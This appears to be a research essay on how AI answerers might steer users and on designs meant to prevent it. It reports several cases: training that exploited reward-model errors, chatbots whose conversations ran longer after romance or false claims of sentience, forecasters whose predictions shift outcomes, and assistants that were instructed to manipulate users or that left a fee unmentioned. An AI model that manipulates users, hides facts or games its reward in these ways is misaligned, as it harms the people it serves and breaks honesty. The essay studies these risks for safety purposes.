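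Training for the twelfth version followed predicted reactions too closely. On real users' conversations, the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%, but the amount of use fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and it now treats anything above 65% as a warning. Cicero's designers avoided the top-scoring draft for a similar reason.

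Meta's characters are the best documented case here of the reward claim in a product that millions of people use. Meta compares replies while preparing the training data, so the finished character can write in a way that keeps people talking without using a reaction model.

Messages that keep people talking may not be good for them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Conversations also lasted longer after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. The study doesn't show that these messages caused people to stay, since people already attached to a chatbot may invite such messages and also talk longer. But a model trained to predict whether users continue could learn the association even if it isn't causal, and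 training a chatbot on those predictions would then favour romance and claims of sentience.

### Can models predict their effect without training for it?

A language model may learn to predict people's responses just from being trained on a lot of conversation. Researchers test this by giving ordinary models a task that requires changing someone's mind.

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) presents a persuasion game called MindGames, in which a persuader tries to get a listener to choose a particular one of three proposals. The listener is a program that has only some of the facts and has preferences about things such as safety or speed of development. It always makes the best choice given its information and preferences, and describes both if asked. The persuader can't lie, and has to reveal certain facts while holding back others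 that would make a rival proposal more attractive.

In one condition, the persuader could see what the listener knew and wanted, while in the other, the persuader had to find out by asking. The researchers compared 124 people with several models, mainly OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024.

| Persuader | Listener's knowledge and preferences shown | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22% | 29% |
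| o1-preview | 78% | Not clearly above the 10% chance level |

When the listener's knowledge and wants were shown, o1-preview was far better than people at working out which facts would lead the listener to the right choice. It did badly when it had to ask for that information, mainly because it seldom asked. People asked about everything the listener knew and wanted in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%.

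The game therefore supports the ability claim only for cases where the model already has the relevant information about its listener. Users often volunteer much of this information by explaining their situation and what they hope to hear. But people are far less predictable than a program that always chooses rationally. Also, o1-preview is more than two years old, so its failure to ask questions is weak evidence about current models.

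*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether newer models can produce a belief through actions instead of words. The model moves characters and objects between rooms, and each character believes what it last saw. To make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, for example, the model can bring both of them there, send Liam out, and then move Ava. Harder tasks involve beliefs about other characters' beliefs, or several beliefs at once.

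Across 600 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only one of six models to beat the 40 human participants, although its success varied more with the setting of the story. The comparison is approximate because people used a click-and-drag display while the models worked in text. Both people and models succeeded more often at producing true beliefs than false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about six times as high for true beliefs. Producing a false belief takes more planning, because the model must also keep the character from seeing anything that would correct it.

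The researchers gave the models their goals, so neither experiment shows that a model would try to influence anyone without being told to. Both experiments also measure choices and beliefs in simple artificial worlds, so they are limited evidence that a model could predict how a worried patient would react to different wordings of a diagnosis.

Some evidence suggests that models don't fully use this ability unless prompted. In *SOTOPIA-TOM*, YS, Wang and colleagues (2026) had groups of language models handle 160 workplace situations in which each model had secrets to keep and facts to share. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o to keep track of what the others believed, its rate of serious leaks fell from 9.9% to 2.7%, and its overall score for handling information rose from 15% to 40%. The model and its goals were the same in both cases. An assistant that doesn't normally choose its words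 for their effect on the listener may therefore start to do so when its instructions change, without further training.

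## How could an answerer be kept from steering its users?

An answer affects the world through a chain of causes. The user reads it and forms a belief, then acts on the belief, and the action helps to bring about an outcome. If the answerer's training or planning attaches a score to that outcome, the score depends on the answer through every link:

answer → user's belief → user's action → outcome → score.

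Bakhtin and colleagues built Cicero to use this chain. Its reaction model predicts how other players will act in response to a message, and its value function scores the resulting position.

Proposals for safer answerers target different links in the chain that runs from an answer, through its effect on people, to the answerer's score. A counterfactual oracle is scored only on answers that nobody has read, which cuts the chain. Path-specific objectives leave the chain in place but give no credit for effects that pass through a chosen link. Penalties for shifting users' preferences change what the score measures. All of these remove or weaken an incentive to steer people, but an answerer without that incentive can still change what its users do.

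### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasting shows the problem most clearly, because the intended score is simply accuracy. Researchers call a forecast *performative* if making it changes the probability of what it forecasts. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if nobody reads a forecast. If depositors read that it will fail with probability q, some of them withdraw their money, and the chance of failure becomes

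r(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

A common way to score such a forecast is by squared error, which is (1 − q)² if the bank fails and q² if it survives. The expected error is then

r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q² = 0.1 + 0.6q − 0.6q².

| Forecast q | Chance of failure once people read it | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.154 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Only the forecast of 0.5 is self-consistent (still correct after people have read it), and it has the highest expected error. A forecaster that accounts for its own effect would announce either 0 or 1. The bank probably survives after one and probably fails after the other, but both have the same expected error, so the score does not favour the bank's survival.

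When forecasts have no influence, squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that honest forecasts get the best expected score. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that no such rule keeps this property in general once forecasts affect outcomes. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, meaning that it doesn't match the probability that results from announcing it. In the paper's example, the self-consistent forecasts of a bank run are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under its formula for depositors' reactions, the forecaster gets the lowest squared error by announcing a 100% chance of a run, which makes the actual chance about 95%.

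A better scoring rule helps only a little. For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that designers who know a limit on the forecast's influence can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as they like to a self-consistent one. But the rule must then reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, and if there are several self-consistent forecasts, it still favours the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

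They also describe a different kind of training. Each round adjusts the forecast while treating the outcome's probability as fixed, then updates that probability based on how people react. In the first bank example, a forecaster that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.18, then 0.244, and approaches 0.5. No step rewards it for endangering the bank, yet the bank's risk ends up five times as high as it was without a forecast.

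A good record of accuracy wouldn't reveal this. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can be well calibrated on outcomes it influences and still have the largest possible expected error. The forecast of 0.5 is an example, since banks given a 50% chance of failing would fail half the time.

Developers usually train forecasters on past events, which no forecast can change, so it isn't obvious why a forecaster would take its own influence into account. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways this could happen. A system might compare candidate forecasts by their expected score, much as Cicero compares drafts. Developers or markets might keep whichever systems score best in use, which favours those that happen to influence outcomes. A system trained only on past events might also keep pursuing accuracy once its forecasts can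 affect outcomes.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle to remove this incentive. After the oracle answers, there is a small random chance of an *erasure*, in which nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system then waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Persuasive wording can't improve the score, because people read only the answers whose score is already fixed at zero. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) expresses the same point as a diagram in which no path leads from the actual world to the oracle's reward.

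For the bank, the score now depends only on cases where the chance of failure is 0.1. The expected error is 0.1 − 0.2q + q², which is lowest at q = 0.1, so the oracle forecasts 0.1. Once depositors read the forecast, the chance of failure rises to 0.18.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone read them, and its error on those fell to zero. Its published forecasts were still wrong, because publication raised each company's profit to 1.3 times the amount the network had learned to predict.

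Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that an answer computed as if nobody will read it describes the wrong situation, because anyone who reads it knows that assumption is false. A depositor wants to know how safe the bank is now that the forecast is public, and the forecast of 0.1 is too low.

For warnings, though, it is often right for an oracle to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. If it forecasts that a dam will burst and engineers then repair the dam, the forecast was useful even though it didn't come true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes this argument for questions about future risks, where people want to use a prediction to prevent the outcome it describes.

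The more serious limits are practical. If erasures happen 1% of the time, the oracle gets one scored example for every hundred questions. There must also be an automatic way to check the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors still test the treatment during an erasure, without having seen the answer. People also can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which they had read the second one's answer.

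*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version that erases answers only inside the system's planning model, so users don't lose any real answers. The forecasts are then only as good as that model's representation of a world where nobody reads the answer. Either version suits questions with a measurable result. Most requests to a chat assistant, such as explaining a tax rule or commenting on a letter, have no later outcome that would show whether the answer was right.

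### Removing the choice of answer

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, since people consult an oracle to be influenced by what they learn. Heitzig sees the danger in the oracle's freedom to choose among self-confirming answers, so the proposed oracle reports a range that a rule fixes in advance. For a simple question about a probability, under mild assumptions, the range runs from the probability without any information to the self-consistent forecast that someone would reach from there by asking repeatedly. For the bank, the range is 0.1 to 0.5.

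A neural network would predict how people would react to each possible report, and a separate search procedure would work out the range. Developers could then train the network for accuracy alone, since it wouldn't choose the report. But under the same assumptions, publishing the range still raises the bank's chance of failure to somewhere between 0.18 and 0.5. Heitzig also leaves open how the network could learn to predict reactions to reports that nobody ever makes.

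*Scientist AI*, a design for an AI system that makes predictions without pursuing goals, divides the work in a similar way. Its predictor learns what the evidence supports, and *AI Safety* (2026) explains that training never rewards a prediction for the effects it has after release. A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to release. According to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), it may release a forecast only if the predictor would still make that forecast after accounting for the effect of its release. The scaffold can also release nothing. In the bank example, it would have to publish either 0.5 or nothing, and publishing nothing is clearly better for the bank. The decision to release a forecast can therefore steer people even if the forecast is honest, which gives considerable power to whoever writes the scaffold's rules.

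### Two forecasters with opposing scores

People often use forecasts to decide what to do, so a forecaster can also improve its score by influencing the decision. Suppose a manager must choose between project A, with a 50% chance of success, and project B, with a 25% chance. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. If it is honest, the manager picks A and the forecaster's average score is −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, the manager picks B, which is less likely to succeed but easier to predict, and the average score rises to −0.56.

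Hudson's remedy is to ask two forecasters and give each its own score minus the other's. A forecaster then gains nothing by persuading the manager to pick the more predictable project, since that would help both equally. It can gain only by predicting the chosen project's outcome more accurately than its rival. Hudson proves that, among scoring methods that don't build in which outcomes are desirable, only zero-sum methods like this one give that guarantee.

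In a simulation with eight possible actions, models trained without the remedy steered the simulated user towards predictable actions, and the user's benefit soon levelled off, whereas it kept rising when models were trained with the remedy. Hudson also applied the remedy to a model that had already learned to steer. Training that compared two slightly different predictions from that model reduced the steering faster and further than only removing the incentive to steer. However, the proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities, and chat assistants rarely reply with probabilities that anyone could score against a rival's.

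### No credit for influence along a chosen path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) starts from the difficulty of specifying how a system should influence people. For example, few developers would want to specify which political views a recommender system should encourage. The researchers call parts of the world like users' political views *delicate*, because they are easy to manipulate and hard to write a goal for. Their method lets the system's actions affect delicate parts of the world but doesn't reward the system for those effects.

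To do this, the designers choose a default action and predict how the delicate part would develop after it. They then score every other action as if the delicate part had developed in that way. If *a* is the action, *ā* the default, *z* the state of the delicate part and R the reward, the system maximises

R(a, z(ā)) instead of R(a, z(a)).

In their example, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. A shortcut would earn 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary reward-maximising robot pushes the person into the river and takes the shortcut. A robot with a path-specific objective evaluates its plans as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, this robot does use the shortcut, because it can respond to changes in the delicate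 part even though it gets no reward for causing them.

In the bank example, designers could treat the depositors' reaction as delicate and silence as the default. The best forecast would then be 0.1, the same as the counterfactual oracle's. The oracle's designers create real cases in which nobody reads the forecast, whereas a path-specific objective relies on simulating those cases, which requires a causal model of how people react. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments alone can't reveal the necessary effects when they unfold over several steps.

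Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific scoring on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grew more interested in whatever they were shown, and every ten steps the training procedure replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best. Path-specific scoring slowed the drift in users' tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift, because good recommendations changed tastes even when nothing rewarded the change. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if accidental effects on the delicate part of the system, here users' tastes, are harmless, and Farquhar and colleagues consider that hard to prove.

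An answerer raises a further difficulty, because answers are meant to change beliefs. If its designers treated all of a user's beliefs as delicate, a clear explanation would earn no more credit than no answer at all. They would have to treat something narrower as delicate, such as the user's attachment to the assistant or taste for a brand. The answerer could then earn credit for teaching someone how mortgages work, but not for making them reluctant to consult anyone else.

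*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) describes a method meant to make a language model's reports change in response to evidence but not to pressure, such as a user's confident tone. The method finds the internal activity that controls the model's answer, stated confidence and caveats, then sets that activity to match what the model would have reported without the pressure. This guards against users swaying the model, but it is connected to the problem of the model steering users, because a model that learned to please users may agree with them for the sake of their reaction. The method depends on separating pressure from evidence, and the two can overlap. The paper counts prestige as pressure, although a pharmacist's confidence about a drug dose is also some evidence that the dose is right.

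### Penalties for changing what users want

A system with no incentive to steer its users can still do so by accident, so *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measures these effects and penalises them. A model trained on records of what users saw and chose predicts how a new recommender would change people's tastes before anyone uses it. The paper then compares the predicted tastes with two baselines: users' initial tastes and the tastes they would develop if they received random recommendations. The second baseline roughly approximates how people would change on their own.

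Let *x* be an item the user chooses, *u* the user's tastes under the recommender, *u₀* the initial tastes and *u\** the tastes under random recommendations. If r is the engagement an item would produce for someone with given tastes, the recommender maximises

Σ [r(x, u) + r(x, u₀) + r(x, u\*)],

where the sum runs over time. A recommender that changes people until they love its content does well on the first term, but the other two measure whether that content would also have suited the people they were or might have become.

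The researchers tested this on simulated users who became more predictable, and therefore easier to engage, if their tastes moved in certain directions. A short-horizon recommender considered only the next choice, while a long-horizon one planned for total engagement.

| Recommender | Engagement with the tastes it produced | With initial tastes | With tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
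| Short-horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender made users enjoy items they would have slightly disliked at the start. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but a company that earns its money from engagement might disagree.

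The penalty worked almost as well when the recommender trained only on the learned model of users. But that model underestimated the harm from the unpenalised recommender, predicting a total of 8.91 on the three measures when the true total was 6.33. A system could therefore escape the penalty by shifting tastes in ways the model doesn't predict. The penalty can also discourage changes that people want, such as learning to enjoy difficult music. The researchers accept this drawback for the sake of caution, since they don't claim to know which changes are good.

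Like Cicero, this method needs a model that predicts how people will react. Cicero uses its model to find messages that will get other players to act in its favour, while Carroll and colleagues use theirs to detect and penalize influence.

### Cicero's design choices as limits

Some of Cicero's features also limit how far it steers people, although Meta's researchers introduced them mainly to make it play well.

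Cicero bases its messages on its real plan. An answerer could do something similar by settling on its estimate before considering how the user will react, and then keeping its words consistent with that estimate. This would rule out inventing a risk to make someone more careful, as well as helpful exaggeration, like that of the simulated speakers who earned more for their listener by saying false things. The rule doesn't cover what the answerer leaves out, and a selection of true facts can still mislead. It also fails if the estimate was chosen for its effect. In the bank example, a forecaster could report its real estimate but still have settled on 1 because announcing it makes failure likely.

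Rejecting the worst drafts without seeking the best one weakens steering but doesn't end it. If the scores of eight drafts follow a bell curve, the best is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, while a random pick from the top five is 0.55 above it. When Cicero's filter applies, it therefore raises the average score nearly two-fifths as much as always sending the top draft would. If the scores measure benefit to users, they also often get a merely acceptable answer instead of the best one.

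Whether a filter that drops the worst replies steers users depends largely on whose interests define "worst". Suppose a phone company's assistant writes eight true replies about a contract, three of which mention the cancellation fee. If the filter scores replies by the chance of a sale, it drops those three. The customer then never learns about the fee, even though the assistant never picks its most persuasive reply. The same filter could protect the customer if it dropped the replies most likely to leave someone with a false idea of the cost.

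Cicero plans its messages only for their effect on the current turn, which prevents it from building someone's trust over several turns to exploit that trust later. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend a similar limit for another of their designs, an oracle restricted to a list of safe answers. Each reward must depend on only one answer, because a series of individually harmless answers could be dangerous in combination. The drawback is that an answerer gets no credit for patient teaching or for a clarifying question that helps two replies later.

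A short horizon also protects users less than it seems to. Carroll and colleagues' short-horizon recommender still changed its users' tastes, though less than the long-horizon one did. Cicero's horizon is short in only one respect, because its value function estimates the score at the end of the game. If a company keeps whichever version of an assistant retains the most users over a month, it has selected for effects over a month, even if no version plans beyond the next reply.

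Cicero's predictions are also easy to record. A log could list every draft with its predicted reaction, its score and whether the program sent it. An auditor could then check whether an assistant had repeatedly dropped replies that mentioned a fee. Logging makes steering easier to detect, and therefore riskier for the company responsible, but logging alone doesn't prevent it.

The logs would contain predictions about what influences each user, which is sensitive information. An ordinary assistant has no separate reaction model, so a developer would have to build one to log its predictions, and could then use it to persuade users. A log would also miss any steering that the language model learned in training. If the language model learned to write replies that keep people talking, all eight drafts may do so, and their scores will look normal.

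### Keeping the prediction and changing the goal

Some of these limits would make answers worse, because explaining something well requires predicting what the reader will understand. A doctor who calls a test result "positive" needs to anticipate that some patients will take this as good news. An assistant that ignored its readers would explain a diagnosis to a nurse and to a frightened relative in the same words. Removing a language model's ability to make such predictions would also be hard, because the model learns from conversations in which people respond to one another.

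The alternative is to keep the prediction but stop the chain at the user's belief. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that the answerer itself gives to statement *i*, and *bᵢ(m)* the probability that the user is predicted to give it after reading answer *m*. The answerer could choose the answer with the lowest

E(m) = Σ (bᵢ(m) − pᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over the statements that matter to the question. What the user does next doesn't enter the formula, so the answerer gains nothing by producing a particular action.

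This score can detect deception that checking each sentence separately would miss. In the earlier example, France's two true but reassuring facts left England thinking an attack was 20% likely instead of 50%, a squared error of 0.09. Telling England all four facts would reduce the error to zero.

Somebody still has to decide which statements matter. If the cancellation fee isn't on the list, the formula doesn't penalize the answerer for leaving it out. The answerer might also bring users' beliefs into line with its own by sounding authoritative rather than by helping them understand, and it would then spread its mistakes as effectively as its correct beliefs. Developers could guard against this by giving users new questions that they can answer only if they have understood the explanation. For performative questions, the formula doesn't settle what the answerer should believe. The bank's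 chance of failure depends on the forecast, so designers would still need to adopt a rule like Heitzig's or have the answerer stay silent.

Changing the goal also helps only if a model's behaviour follows its goal, and recent evidence on this is mixed. In an experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), language models reported on a fictional character's investments, and hiding information could protect the character's gains. The researchers told the models that their own performance was scored separately. Changing what earned that score shifted the reporting preference of a Gemma model by about 6 percentage points and that of a Qwen model by 11, while changing the character's payoff shifted them by 1 and 3. This suggests that a model's own objective matters more than the incentives in the story it is given. But the comparison was exploratory, the two kinds of stakes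 weren't equal in size, and even the larger shifts were modest.

*CogManip* (2026) instructed assistants to steer users towards a particular option, prolong the conversation or make the user more dependent. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its mix of manipulation strategies and tended towards emotional ones that weaken a user's resistance, while GPT-5.4 hardly changed. Deleting these instructions might therefore make one assistant noticeably safer but have almost no effect on another. Any manipulation that remains most likely comes from training.
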